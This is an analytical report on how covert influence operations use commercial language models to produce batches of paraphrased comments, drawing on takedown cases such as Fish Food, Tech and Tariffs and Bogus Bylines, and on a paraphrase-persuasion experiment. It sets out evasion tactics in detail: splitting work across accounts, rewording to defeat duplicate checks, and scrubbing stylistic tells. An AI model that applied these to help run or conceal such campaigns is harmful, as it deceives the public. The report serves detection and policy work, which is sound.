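# Request volume and paraphrased messages as signs of influence operations: what AI model providers can detect and limit

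## Influence operations and what a model provider can see

An influence operation is a deceptive attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments, state media and political activists run such operations, as do advertising firms that sell the service to clients. They have traditionally used fake social media accounts, fake news sites and paid writers. Operators now also use language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, to write the messages. This involves the model providers, even though the messages appear on social platforms such as X, Facebook and Telegram. Model providers are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which run the models and sell or give access to them.

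OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) defines influence operations as attempts to manipulate public opinion or political outcomes by people who hide their identity or intentions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses a looser definition, which requires an intent to deceive, distort or covertly influence and treats concealment of the origin or sponsor as typical. Neither definition requires the message to be false. Some of the accounts described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) posted complaints about electricity prices next to links to legitimate news stories. The deception is usually about who is speaking, so a provider cannot find influence operations by checking facts.

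An invented example shows what the other terms mean. A property company wants the town of Alder Bay to drop a planned tram line, but does not want its name on the campaign. An employee asks a model for ten short comments, each in the voice of a different resident, all arguing that the tram will push up rents. The model writes as a retired nurse: "Thirty years on Mill Road and I only just cover the rent now. Put a stop outside and I'm gone." It writes as a student: "cool, a tram, to take me from the flat i can't afford to the lecture i'm late for". In a third comment, a baker says that the landlord has mentioned the tram twice already and that the reason is easy to guess.

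The nurse, the student and the baker are personas, invented identities in whose voices someone writes or posts. The ten comments are message variants: they make the same point in different words. When ten fake accounts post them under a local newspaper's story, the company is astroturfing, that is, making an organised campaign look like spontaneous public opinion. (Rents in Alder Bay may well go up. That changes nothing.)

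### Why operators want variants

Many networks of automated accounts used to rely on *copypasta*, the same block of text posted over and over, because writing fresh text for hundreds of accounts takes a lot of people. The repetition also made the networks easy to spot. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) reports that some well-resourced state propagandists moved away from copypasta towards better-developed personas run by hand. It also predicts that language models could give propagandists both the scale of automated networks and the variety of hand-run ones.

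Social platforms have rules against duplicated posts. Twitter, now X, banned duplicative posting in May 2022, whether by one account or several in concert, and Saliou (2022), in *Twitter bans duplicated tweets*, expected the ban to limit astroturfing. X still forbids repeatedly posting identical or nearly identical posts. According to its copypasta page, as of 2024, X first shows the duplicates to fewer people, and removes posts or suspends accounts when the copying also breaks its rules on manipulation and spam. Meta, which runs Facebook and Instagram, reduces the distribution of posts when seemingly separate accounts or pages push the same content at high rates.

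All of this is easy to enforce while the text stays the same, since a computer only has to compare strings of characters. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured how rewording affects detection. They took real messages from up to 195 public Telegram channels and added fictional campaigns of five to twenty channels, with each campaign channel hiding its campaign posts among ten ordinary posts a day. They then scored how well various detectors ranked the campaign channels above the real ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Matching identical text scored 1 when every channel pasted the same message, but only 0.36 to 0.53 once a language model had reworded the message for each channel.

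Comparing meaning instead of wording brought the campaigns back into view, provided each channel posted four campaign messages a day. At one a day, with a vague claim, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one that belonged to the campaign. So rewording does not make a campaign invisible. It takes away the platform's cheapest check and leaves one that works on loud campaigns and struggles with quiet ones. (The campaigns were synthetic, and their channels only two weeks old. Real operators often use older accounts, which probably makes them harder to catch.)

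Varying the wording also makes one operator's messages look like the views of many people, whereas ten identical complaints would look like one person with ten accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a hundred accounts that seem to belong to ordinary citizens and all push one political view over a week.

### The provider's view and the platform's view

An operator first collects email addresses and social media accounts, then prepares material, then posts it. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) places the company in the middle of that sequence, after the email and internet companies and before the social platforms.

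The provider can read the instruction given to the model. In the Alder Bay case, one sentence asking for ten residents with one opinion reveals the whole scheme, and the newspaper and the social platform never see it. The prompts and files around such a request can reveal as much. The operators whom OpenAI banned in 2026 wrote in Simplified Chinese while asking for comments in English, and connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. They also uploaded work reports on how to keep fake accounts active, and one group often asked for a set number of comments with a short character limit. A provider also holds sign-up details and, for paying customers, payment records.

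A model provider usually can't track text after the user copies it out. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that it does not always know how people distribute what its models write, and Anthropic says its visibility ends when an operation goes live. To learn more, the provider's staff have to search the public internet for the text, as outside researchers do, or rely on tips and on data from other companies.

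Unlike a model provider, a social platform knows when each account joined, when it posts, who follows it and how many people saw its posts, and it can trace a network outwards from a few bad accounts. DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, describes how X discovered a farm of about 200,000 automated accounts, of which 200 were posting about American AI and energy policy. A provider that had caught someone writing for those 200 would have had little reason to suspect the rest. But the platform cannot see why ten accounts are making the same complaint. They could belong to ten annoyed tenants, and *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cautions that not every coordinated pattern comes from manipulation.

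| | Model provider | Social platform |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction behind the text | Visible word for word | Hidden |
| Drafts that nobody posted | Visible | Hidden |
| The text itself | As the model wrote it | As someone posted it, perhaps after editing, mixed with text from other sources |
| The account | The one that asked: sign-up, connection and any payment data | The ones that posted: age, history, followers, connection data |
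| Place and time of posting | Usually unknown | Known, on its own service |
| Readers | Unknown | Views, replies and shares, on its own service |
| When evidence appears | Often before anything goes out | After posting |

Neither company sees the whole operation. Operators often use several social platforms and, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), sometimes several AI models. One of those may be an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing its use. A provider that finds a small amount of suspicious activity may be seeing all of a small operation or part of a large one.

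A provider also cannot tell from the text how many people will see it. In one operation that OpenAI describes, some generated posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none. OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them, which a provider does not see.

### What the provider can count

A model provider can measure two quantities. Request volume is how much an account asks of a model in a given time, counted in requests, tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) or finished messages. Paraphrase multiplicity is the number of message variants that one account, or a group of linked accounts, produces for the same point. Accounts are linked if evidence suggests that the same people run them.

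Request volume and paraphrase multiplicity are different signals. The Alder Bay employee made one request and got back ten messages totaling a few hundred tokens, less than a student uses on a homework question, so the request volume was trivial but the multiplicity was ten. A firm that has a model translate a 300-page repair manual uses several hundred times as many tokens and produces no variants. If the employee had used ten accounts to request one comment each, every account would show a multiplicity of one, and only someone who had linked the accounts would count ten.

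What counts as high volume also depends on how people reach the model. In chat use, a person types into a website or app, reads the answer and types again, so their patience roughly limits the number of messages. Through a programming interface (API), a customer's own software sends the requests, and it can send thousands an hour if the account allows. Five thousand short messages a day would be very unusual from a chat account but normal from an API account that writes product descriptions for an online shop.

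API use also hides information that a provider can see in a chat window. API requests are commonly independent of each other, so ten variants of a message can arrive as ten separate requests connected only by a shared template. The account holder may be a business with thousands of users, and in that case the provider sees one customer, not the person who wanted the comments. Operators use both chat and the API. Anthropic found custom software that called its model in fixed batches, and instructions saved in files that operators reused almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. OpenAI banned a network, which ran scams rather than political campaigns, that used a cluster of ChatGPT accounts alongside one API customer.

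### Looking for the signals and limiting the work

Whether a provider should look for high request volume and many paraphrases of the same message as signs of an influence operation is a separate question from whether it should cap or refuse bulk generation because of them. People tend to argue about the two together, but a provider that decides to look for these signs still has to decide whether to limit generation.

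When a provider investigates, software counts requests and paraphrased messages, and a person reads some of what the software flags. This takes staff time and reduces customers' privacy somewhat. If the suspicion is wrong, the reviewer closes the file and the customer may never know. A weak signal can still be useful at this stage if it helps a reviewer decide where to look next.

When a provider limits use by mistake, the customer is harmed. A refusal stops someone's work because of a suspicion, and the Alder Bay request, word for word, could come from a novelist, a teacher preparing a lesson on fake reviews or a tenants' group drafting examples for its members. A general cap applies to everyone, so it doesn't depend on suspicion, but it has to be low enough to hinder operators and high enough to spare the online shop. A cap of fifty variants a day would not have hindered the property company.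 Unlike looking at use, limiting it therefore requires evidence that the limit would hinder operators and prevent enough harm to justify the burden on everyone else.

### The Breakout Scale

Judging an operation's harm requires some measure of how far it spread. OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. *The Breakout Scale* sorts operations into six categories, mainly by how many platforms and communities their content reaches. Nimmo restated the scale, with some changes of wording, in an essay in the collection by Jackson, Smith and colleagues (2022). In the scale, a community is a group of like-minded people with a common source of news or other content, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper. "Platform" also includes newspapers, broadcasters and the statements of celebrities.

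| Category | How far the content has got |
|---|---|
| One | One platform, one community |
| Two | Several platforms but a single community, or several communities on a single platform |
| Three | Several platforms, with several communities sharing it on each |
| Four | Mainstream media report it uncritically, which brings it to new audiences even if the reports do not endorse it |
| Five | Celebrities amplify it: politicians, pop stars, anyone with a major following |
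| Six | It causes a policy response or another real-world effect, or poses a credible risk of one |

In 2020, a call for violence was enough to put an operation in Category Six. The 2022 version requires a credible risk, meaning that the operation shows intent and apparent ability in specific detail, and Nimmo excludes generic threats. This change matters for bulk text, because a thousand machine-written threats that nobody reads would have been in Category Six under the 2020 wording but could be in Category One under the 2022 wording.

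Nimmo designed the scale to measure potential impact. It records whether content reached people, not whether it changed their minds. It also doesn't measure size, so a page with thousands of followers who already agree with it stays in Category One if its content spreads no further. The scale rates long operations moment by moment. The pro-Chinese network Spamouflage was mostly in Category Two, but one of its videos reached Category Five when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted it to 1.7 million followers.

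*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns that aim to go viral but misses those that work by building relationships with a few people or settling into a community. For the latter, a low category is weak evidence of whether the operation succeeded.

Ratings that providers give to operations they have shut down call for some caution. Providers' staff apply the wording differently. For example, Anthropic rated one operation Category Three while finding no evidence that its content had reached anyone beyond the channels and profiles that carried it, which looks more like a Two on Nimmo's wording. Anthropic also stopped several operations before they could build an audience, so a Two may mean that the campaign was weak or that the provider acted quickly, and readers cannot always tell which from the published rating.

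## What takedown reports show about bulk comments

When a model provider bans the people behind an influence operation, it sometimes publishes a takedown report describing where they seem to be, what they asked the model for, where the text appeared and how far it spread. These reports are almost the only public evidence of how operators use commercial models. OpenAI exposed 30 covert operations in the period of about two and a half years ending in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Anthropic publishes similar reports on the operations it finds.

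Someone building a check on request volume or paraphrase multiplicity could work out whether it would have flagged an operation if they knew how much text the operation requested, how many variants came in a batch and how many accounts shared the work. Takedown reports often mention batches, but usually without numbers, and they hardly ever include counts of requests or tokens. They still give a fair idea of which kinds of operation produce many variants and which don't.

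### Operations that asked for comments in batches

The best-documented batch comes from an operation that OpenAI named Fish Food and exposed in February 2026. A set of ChatGPT accounts, at least some of them probably in Russia, generated posts for Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X whose main channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The main user also wrote English comments for accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. One prompt produced seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. Their view counts ranged from 57 to over 150,000.

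OpenAI attributes the uneven views in this batch to the popularity of the accounts. The account with the most views had more than 600,000 followers, and the one with the fewest views had 827. Dividing views by followers mostly supports this explanation, but the large account still got about one view for every four followers, while the small one got about one for every fifteen. The tweets also differed in wording, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of popularity.

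Seven tweets, like the ten Alder Bay comments, are too little text for a check on request volume to flag. A check on paraphrase multiplicity would flag them only with a threshold of seven or lower, which would also flag the many people who ask for ten options for a slogan. Other batches in the same operation were about as small. OpenAI matched one batch to four Telegram posts from four different accounts. Two of the posts quoted the other two, so the operation was partly replying to itself. In another case, the user pasted an article from REST Media, an outlet that outside researchers have linked to Rybar, and asked for a set of comments on it. Three Telegram channels each posted one of the comments with a link to the article.

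The user behind those small batches also made much more revealing requests. They asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could sell, including a network of amplifiers, and to edit a proposal for what looked like an election interference team in Africa. The user's most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no sign on the ground that any of these plans were carried out, but a reviewer who opened the account because of seven similar tweets would not have needed to look much further to find these requests.

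In June 2026 OpenAI exposed an operation it named Tech and Tariffs, which comes closer to the popular picture of a comment factory. Its operators, probably in China, often asked for a set number of short, colloquial comments. One user described the social media accounts behind the posts as a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. OpenAI mentions "large batches" of comments in Chinese but does not say how large they were.

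This operation's output would have been harder to group by meaning than the phrase "bulk comments" suggests. Its English comments attacked American tariffs and technology policy. Other batches harassed Chinese dissidents, criticised Israel or spread antisemitic claims, and the operators also asked for text in Italian and Japanese. A check that counts variants of one point would have found several medium-sized groups instead of one large one. But the operators stated in the prompt how many comments they wanted, so a check could have used that number without comparing any texts.

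The same report describes a group of X accounts that, from late 2025, posted variations on a false claim that their ChatGPT data had been compromised and that this had damaged their lives. OpenAI believes the accounts belonged to the same X network as Tech and Tariffs, because accounts from the two groups repeatedly amplified each other and once quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. None of the data-breach posts appeared to come from OpenAI's models, so the message's paraphrase multiplicity in OpenAI's logs was apparently zero, even though many accounts were rewording it on X.

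Data Center Bandwagon, the other operation in the June report, posted the complaints that data centres were raising electricity prices. Its operators seem to have worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. They asked ChatGPT for short comments written as if by Americans from various backgrounds. For a separate campaign, they posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers, clerks and investors, to encourage a former Chinese police officer to criticise America. They also asked for code to automate logins across several platforms, and used ChatGPT to extract usernames and attach links to them. Checks for request volume or paraphrased messages would miss these last requests, though they are what someone needs before posting at scale.

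The Trolling Stone operation shows how a count can fail when a team divides the work among accounts. Konstantin Rudnev, whom the press describes as a Russian cult leader, was under arrest in Argentina. Users probably based in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, with some activity likely from Argentina and Kazakhstan, asked ChatGPT for comments about the case in Argentinian Spanish. Some comments defended Rudnev and others attacked the courts. Others, placed under Rolling Stone's posts about music, complained about the magazine's coverage. OpenAI found that different ChatGPT accounts generated comments for different websites, and sometimes generated different comments for the same post. Each account would therefore have had a lower multiplicity than the operation as a whole.

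The user in Pakistan, who had a connection to a for-hire operator, asked ChatGPT for help with instructions that required every fake account to post 20 times a day. This is one of the few production figures in the public record, but it describes posts on social platforms, not requests to a model, and OpenAI does not say how many fake accounts the operation had. If it had fifty, they would have needed 1,000 comments a day, or about 50,000 tokens if a comment averages 50. That is much less text than a 300-page repair manual. A token limit would therefore have missed even this fairly active operation, while a count of finished messages might have caught it if the operators had not spread the work over too many ChatGPT accounts.

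OpenAI's *Operation "STORM-2035"* (2024) describes accounts in Iran that wrote web articles and short comments in English and Spanish. More than a dozen fake personas posted the comments on X, and one posted on Instagram. OpenAI banned the operators, but its *STORM-2035* (2025) reports that they returned, again prompting in Persian and asking for batches of short comments in English and Spanish. Accounts posing as local residents then posted the comments on X. The subjects now included Irish and Venezuelan politics. The ban had evidently not changed how the operators worked, which helps providers recognise them when they return but suggests that a ban may not achieve much.

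OpenAI (2024) also banned a cluster called A2Z that used the API to write comments for X and Facebook. Many praised Azerbaijan, but the rest covered so many subjects that OpenAI suspected a commercial service. OpenAI's October 2024 report listed an operation called Corrupt Comment as a "single-platform commenting network", along with another that posted about elections in Rwanda. In 2025 OpenAI banned accounts in the Philippines that produced short comments in bulk supporting President Ferdinand Marcos, and traced them to a marketing company. Bulk commenting is therefore an established line of work, and some of the people who do it also have ordinary clients.

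The largest stated number of batches comes from an Iranian operation that OpenAI named Bogus Bylines and exposed in October 2026. The operation mainly placed articles by invented journalists, but OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* also has a section on what the company calls "mass commenting". According to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026), the operators had ChatGPT write dozens of batches of hostile replies to posts by Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster critical of Tehran. Other comments portrayed Iran as a victim resisting pressure, or advertised the operators' own articles. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the comments attracted relatively few likes, views or replies.

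"Dozens of batches" is too vague to set a daily threshold from, because neither the size of the batches nor their timing is known. If the Iranian batches were the same size as the set of seven tweets in Fish Food, three dozen of them would make about 250 replies. If the operators asked for fifty at a time, the total would be 1,800. The operation was active for more than a year, and either total might have been spread over that period or concentrated in a few weeks.

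Replies are also harder to group than standalone posts. In 2025 Anthropic described an "influence-as-a-service" business that ran over 100 political personas on X and Facebook for several clients. The operators used Claude to write comments and to decide whether each persona should comment on a post, like it, share it or ignore it. The personas were answering many different posts, so their comments would not be paraphrases of one message, but the operation would send many small requests in the same format. For an operation like this, request volume and repeated instructions are probably better indicators than the number of paraphrases. The fixed batches and reused instruction files that Anthropic reported in 2026 also support this.

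### Operations with little to count

The articles in Bogus Bylines would not have stood out on either measure. OpenAI found nearly 100 of them, published or republished between July 2025 and October 2026, or six or seven a month across seven invented journalists. Even if the operators drafted three for each one that appeared, a busy freelance writer could produce as many. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the number of articles grew after the war between the United States and Iran began in 2026, but other people presumably wrote more about Iran then too.

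The articles also made different points. One, about France's entry ban on the Israeli minister Itamar Ben Gvir, criticised Ben Gvir and Washington's response but supported Israel's security. Another examined the dispute over drafting ultra-Orthodox men into the Israeli army. Software that groups texts by meaning would have had no basis for grouping these two. The articles reached far more people than the comments did. i24NEWS reports that Middle East Monitor, an outlet with nearly two million Facebook followers, ran at least 21 articles under four of the false names.

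A Russian operation that OpenAI named No Bell was even smaller, using a single ChatGPT account. The user, probably in Russia, wrote social media posts and long articles about African geopolitics. One article proposed the president of Angola for the Nobel Peace Prize, and the user told the model that the aim was to antagonise Donald Trump's team. Many of the articles appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with that byline but no sign of Godsin in Norwegian research records. Godsin's photograph matched one on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

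With only one account, the provider had no others to link it to, and a professional opinion writer's activity would look much the same. The user's instructions were stronger evidence. The user sometimes asked for text without em-dashes and for writing in the style of a human journalist, and some prompts contained feedback in Russian that the user attributed to a manager.

*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a campaign around the International Burke Institute that had even less to count. The institute's website presented it as an expert community based in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI examined 36 articles credited to its experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. None of the website's articles came from OpenAI's models. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the articles on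 X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, and replies to real Substack users that typically asked them to follow the institute. OpenAI calls these "isolated promotional posts".

A real think tank's press officer would make much the same requests, and perhaps more of them, but would be unlikely to tell the model to remove any linguistic clue that the writer was Russian, as these operators did. The operators also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at readers in Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye. The operation's channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, far more than the institute's own accounts.

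The operation with the greatest reach in OpenAI's record is the worst fit for the two signals, request volume and paraphrased messages. The operators of Dark Clark, as OpenAI named it, were in Russia and ran a front organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center through an invented person, Mia Clark. The centre recruited people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and Antoniuk notes that much of its published work was original research by those employees. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. Bot Mutiny reports that in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign content, though they did use ChatGPT for some, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

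One of the operators' stories shows how such an operation can get press coverage with a single message sent to the right people. They claimed that in May 2026 they used a false email address to pose as an education authority in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles regard as a war criminal. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some of which included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. The operators' reports also claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI does not take their account of their impact at face value.

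### The cases side by side

The table covers the OpenAI cases with enough detail to judge. "Not given" marks a figure that OpenAI left out of its report.

| Operation | Text requested from the model | Accounts using the model | Would request volume stand out? | Would paraphrase multiplicity stand out? | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech and Tariffs, 2026 | Large batches of short comments; sizes not given | A cluster; number not given | Impossible to say without counts | Yes | One |
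| Data Center Bandwagon, 2026 | Short comments in several voices; quantity not given | A cluster; number not given | Impossible to say without counts | Probably | Not given |
| STORM-2035, 2024 and 2025 | Batches of short comments; also articles in 2024 | A set of accounts | Impossible to say without counts | Probably | Two, low end (2024) |
| Bogus Bylines, comments, 2026 | Dozens of batches of replies, and other comments | A cluster | Impossible to say without counts | Yes | Two |
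| Fish Food, 2026 | Seven tweets from one prompt; total not given | A set with one main user; number not given | Not from the known batches | Yes, if seven is enough | Three, top end |
| Trolling Stone, 2026 | Batches of comments, and short articles; sizes not given | Several, in at least three countries; number not given | Unlikely for any one account | Yes, after linking the accounts | Four, low end |
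| Burke Institute, 2026 | Isolated posts and replies; total not given | A cluster; number not given | No | Unlikely | Three, lower end |
| No Bell, 2026 | Long articles and social media posts; total not given | One | No | No | Four, low end |
| Bogus Bylines, articles, 2026 | Nearly 100 articles published or republished in 15 months | The same cluster as the comments | No | No | Four |
| Dark Clark, 2026 | Mostly internal reports | A cluster | No | No | Five |

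Request volume looks like a weak sign of influence operations in takedown reports, though partly because evidence is lacking. The reports describe no operation that a volume count would clearly have caught. Such counts may be missing because nobody thought them interesting, or because they were unremarkable. The known batches suggest the second explanation, since short comments use few tokens.

Paraphrase multiplicity is a better sign than request volume, but mostly for operations near the bottom of OpenAI's impact scale. Trolling Stone largely fits this pattern even though OpenAI placed it in Category Four, because that rating reflects Argentinian news sites running some of its articles, while its typical Facebook posts drew single-digit engagement. Fish Food is then the comment operation with the widest reach, and its most successful tweet came from an account that already had a huge audience.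 Across its 30 cases, OpenAI also finds that operations that get material into real media outlets generally reach further than those that rely on fake social media accounts.

Some of this follows from the scale itself. A story in the mainstream media puts an operation in Category Four, so an operation that only posts comments needs a journalist or celebrity to pick one up to score that high. Platforms also remove fake accounts, which limits the reach of their comments. X, for example, appears to have suspended all of the accounts that quoted the same post in the false ChatGPT data-breach campaign. The scale also doesn't measure harassment. Dozens of batches of hostile replies can wear down a broadcaster's staff and discourage viewers from commenting, even if nobody shares the replies.

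Comment batches rarely reach many people, but providers still have reason to investigate them because they can lead to other activity by the same people. The Burke Institute investigation started with AI-generated social media posts and led OpenAI to a website, a false list of experts and a set of Telegram channels. In Fish Food, the comments led to a user who was drafting plans for election interference. A check that flags requests for multiple variants would still have missed No Bell and Dark Clark, because their operators did not ask for variants.

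### How the operations came to light

OpenAI seldom explains why it began investigating an account. Its February, June and August 2026 reports describe seven influence operations, counting the Chinese "cyber special operations", and explain how the investigation began for two of them. A lead from Meta started the No Bell investigation. The Burke Institute case began with the AI-generated posts, though OpenAI does not say how it found them. None of the seven descriptions mentions an alert about request volume or repeated paraphrases.

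Takedown reports that don't say what started an investigation are weak evidence about which signals work. Operators can read the reports too, so a company that has found a good signal has a strong reason not to describe it. Counts of similar messages may have started several of these investigations, but readers can't tell. Judging request volume or paraphrased messages as signals, favorably or not, on the basis of published takedowns is therefore guesswork.

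Earlier knowledge of an operation helps investigators. Microsoft had reported some of the network's websites under the name Storm-2035 before OpenAI described the network. OpenAI then shared information with Meta, which confirmed that the Instagram account belonged to an Iranian operation. By the time the operators returned in 2025, the industry had a name for them and knew their habits.

OpenAI found exact matches for many of the Fish Food comments by searching the public internet for the generated text. This method works well when operators change little before posting. In both Trolling Stone and No Bell, someone removed the em-dashes from a generated article before publishing it, leaving a garbled sentence in the No Bell case. Investigators can still recognize text after such small edits. An operator who rewrote each comment by hand, or passed it through a second model, might leave no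 match at all. That may be why OpenAI found only six of the seven Fish Food tweets, although the seventh may never have been posted.

The published number of matching posts is therefore a minimum. At least six accounts shared one batch, but the count gives little indication of how many accounts the operation controlled. OpenAI also could not establish how the comments got from the ChatGPT user to the accounts that posted them, some of which also posted material from other sources. The same person might have run all of them, or a client might have received the text in a spreadsheet.

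### What the reports leave out

Takedown reports contain only operations that a provider caught and chose to write about, so they can badly misrepresent how common bulk commenting is. In an invented example, 100 operations post masses of comments and another 100 place a few articles each. If a provider catches and reports 60 of the commenters and 10 of the article writers, six in seven operations in its reports will rely on bulk comments, when the real share is half. Reports from any provider that is better at detecting comments would have a similar bias.

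Takedown reports could also miss operations because of how providers find them. A provider that relies on leads from social platforms will mostly learn about operations that the platforms can already see. If it never counts variants of a message, it will miss any operation that only such a count would reveal, and its reports won't show the gap. The reports also leave out operators who use open-weight models. The 30 published cases therefore show what OpenAI's methods found, and a reader can't treat them as a sample of influence operations in general.

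The reports also omit everyone who asked for the same kind of text for an innocent reason. They show that people who run comment operations often ask for batches of short messages, but not how often such requests come from comment operations, which a provider needs to know to design a check. OpenAI wrote in an earlier report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), that a meaningful share of threat activity falls into a "gray zone", where a prompt could be harmless or abusive depending on the context, such as requests for translation, code changes or building a website. A request for ten colloquial comments belongs there as well. No published case includes the number of other accounts that made a similar request that week.

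Even for operations that were caught, missing figures make it hard to test a threshold. A table showing each account's daily requests, the number of variants in each request, and the number of accounts investigators linked would let outsiders test any rule. It would reveal little about how the provider found the operators, and it need not include any messages or users. Neither the February nor the June 2026 report contains such a table, and the closest thing to it is the Fish Food prompt, which is only one prompt.

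Only the provider can see most of what happened inside the model, but outsiders can check what became public. After OpenAI published its Burke Institute findings, Fortune (2026) contacted one of the listed authors, who had not known that the website was using her name. It found that other listed experts had died before the institute existed, and that an internet archive showed nothing published on the site before October 2025. The institute rejected the suggestion that it was not a legitimate think tank. In the Iranian case, Middle East Monitor said it had removed articles identified as AI-generated and was reviewing how it accepts opinion pieces.

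These checks support OpenAI's account of the website and the articles. They cannot confirm who typed the prompts, how many accounts there were or what else those accounts requested, because only OpenAI holds that information. A provider's choice of cases may also reflect its interests. The June 2026 report concerned campaigns against data centres and against OpenAI itself, and in it the company described AI infrastructure as a foundation of American technological leadership. The posts it reproduced were real, and OpenAI gave the campaign against itself the lowest rating on the scale, which a company trying to exaggerate the threat would not do. But outsiders can't tell which operations of similar size it chose not to report.

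## What many versions of one message do to readers

Limiting message variants burdens ordinary customers, so it is justified only if the variants do harm. But takedown reports rarely show whether an operation's messages changed readers' minds.

An operator who can't get a model to reword a comment can still paste the same comment ten times. If that influences readers nearly as much as ten reworded versions, a limit on rewording prevents very little harm, even if the reworded versions have more effect than no comments. Researchers have compared reworded messages with both repeated messages and no messages.

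### Why repeated claims feel true

People tend to rate a claim as truer if they have seen it before, even when they have learned nothing new about it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect and have studied it since the 1970s. The usual explanation is that a familiar claim takes less effort to understand, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. This is often reasonable because true claims tend to come up in many places, but it fails when one person is behind all the repetitions.

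Repeating a claim makes people more likely to believe it, and *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies that found this effect with both identical text and paraphrases. Repetition also makes people think that more of the public believes the claim. In one of the earlier experiments, a single source repeating itself word for word strengthened this impression about as much as several sources using their own words.

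Paraphrases may work better than copies for two reasons. Identical posts are easier to notice, and readers who notice that someone is trying to persuade them may trust a message less each time they see it. Some studies also found that false claims are harder to correct after people have seen them in several wordings.

### The paraphrase experiment

Dash and colleagues compared the two kinds of repetition. They started with tweets from two American disinformation campaigns of 2020: #StopTheSteal, about the presidential election, and #Plandemic, which claimed that an elite was using Covid-19 for profit and power. Software picked out groups of near-identical tweets, and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, rewrote each tweet ten times. The vocabulary of the rewritten tweets was 44% more varied, but they were only about 7% less similar in meaning.

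In mid-2024 the researchers recruited 1,200 American adults, representative of the country by age, sex and party. One group of 401 saw reworded posts, another of 405 saw identical posts, and a control group of 394 saw no such repetition. For the first two groups, seven of the ten posts on a page repeated the campaign's message. Every participant saw one page for each campaign and answered questions right after each page.

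The table shows the differences between groups, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets for the main results. If an interval includes zero, the data are consistent with no difference.

| Outcome | Reworded posts against control | Identical posts against control | Reworded against identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the exact claim (six-point scale) | +0.13 (−0.02 to 0.29) | +0.01 (−0.15 to 0.16) | +0.11 (−0.02 to 0.24) |
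| Belief in the broad narrative, and in a related claim (six-point scale) | +0.02 and +0.05 | +0.08 and +0.13 | −0.06 and −0.08 |
| How many others seem to agree | +1.73 (0.25 to 3.21) | +1.20 (−0.28 to 2.68) | +0.53 (−0.96 to 2.02) |
| Willingness to share a post | −0.06 (−0.17 to 0.06) | −0.19 (−0.30 to −0.08) | +0.08 (−0.01 to 0.18) |

Neither kind of repetition clearly changed what people believed. For the exact claim, the interval for reworded posts reaches at most 0.29 points on a six-point scale, so a large average effect is unlikely in this setting.

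Reworded posts made the false narrative seem more widely accepted, and identical posts did not do so reliably. This does not establish that only rewording creates a false impression of consensus, because identical posts produced about 70% of the same increase and the difference between the two groups was well within chance. The consensus result is also fairly fragile, since its p-value is 0.022 and a strict correction for the five outcomes in the table would require 0.01. The article does not give the scale of the consensus question, so it is hard to say whether 1.73 is large.

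The clearest difference was in willingness to share. People who saw identical posts were less willing to share one than the control group, while people who saw reworded posts were about as willing as the control group. When asked what they remembered, some people who saw identical posts wrote only that the messages were copied and pasted. Rewording may therefore help an operator mostly by not putting readers off. Even for sharing, though, the difference between the identical and reworded groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

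Reworded posts raised belief in the exact claim more among Republicans than among Democrats, and raised perceived consensus more among people who knew less about the topic. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so the results are tentative. If the second result holds up, a local dispute such as the one over the Alder Bay tram would be easier to manipulate than a famous conspiracy theory, because people tend to know less about it.

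The experiment could understate the effect of a real campaign, and Dash and colleagues consider their results a likely lower bound. Belief in the claims was low, averaging about 2.5 out of 6 for the exact claim, and repetition works best on claims that people are unsure about. Participants also answered within minutes of a single exposure, while in earlier research, repetition worked better when it was spread over time.

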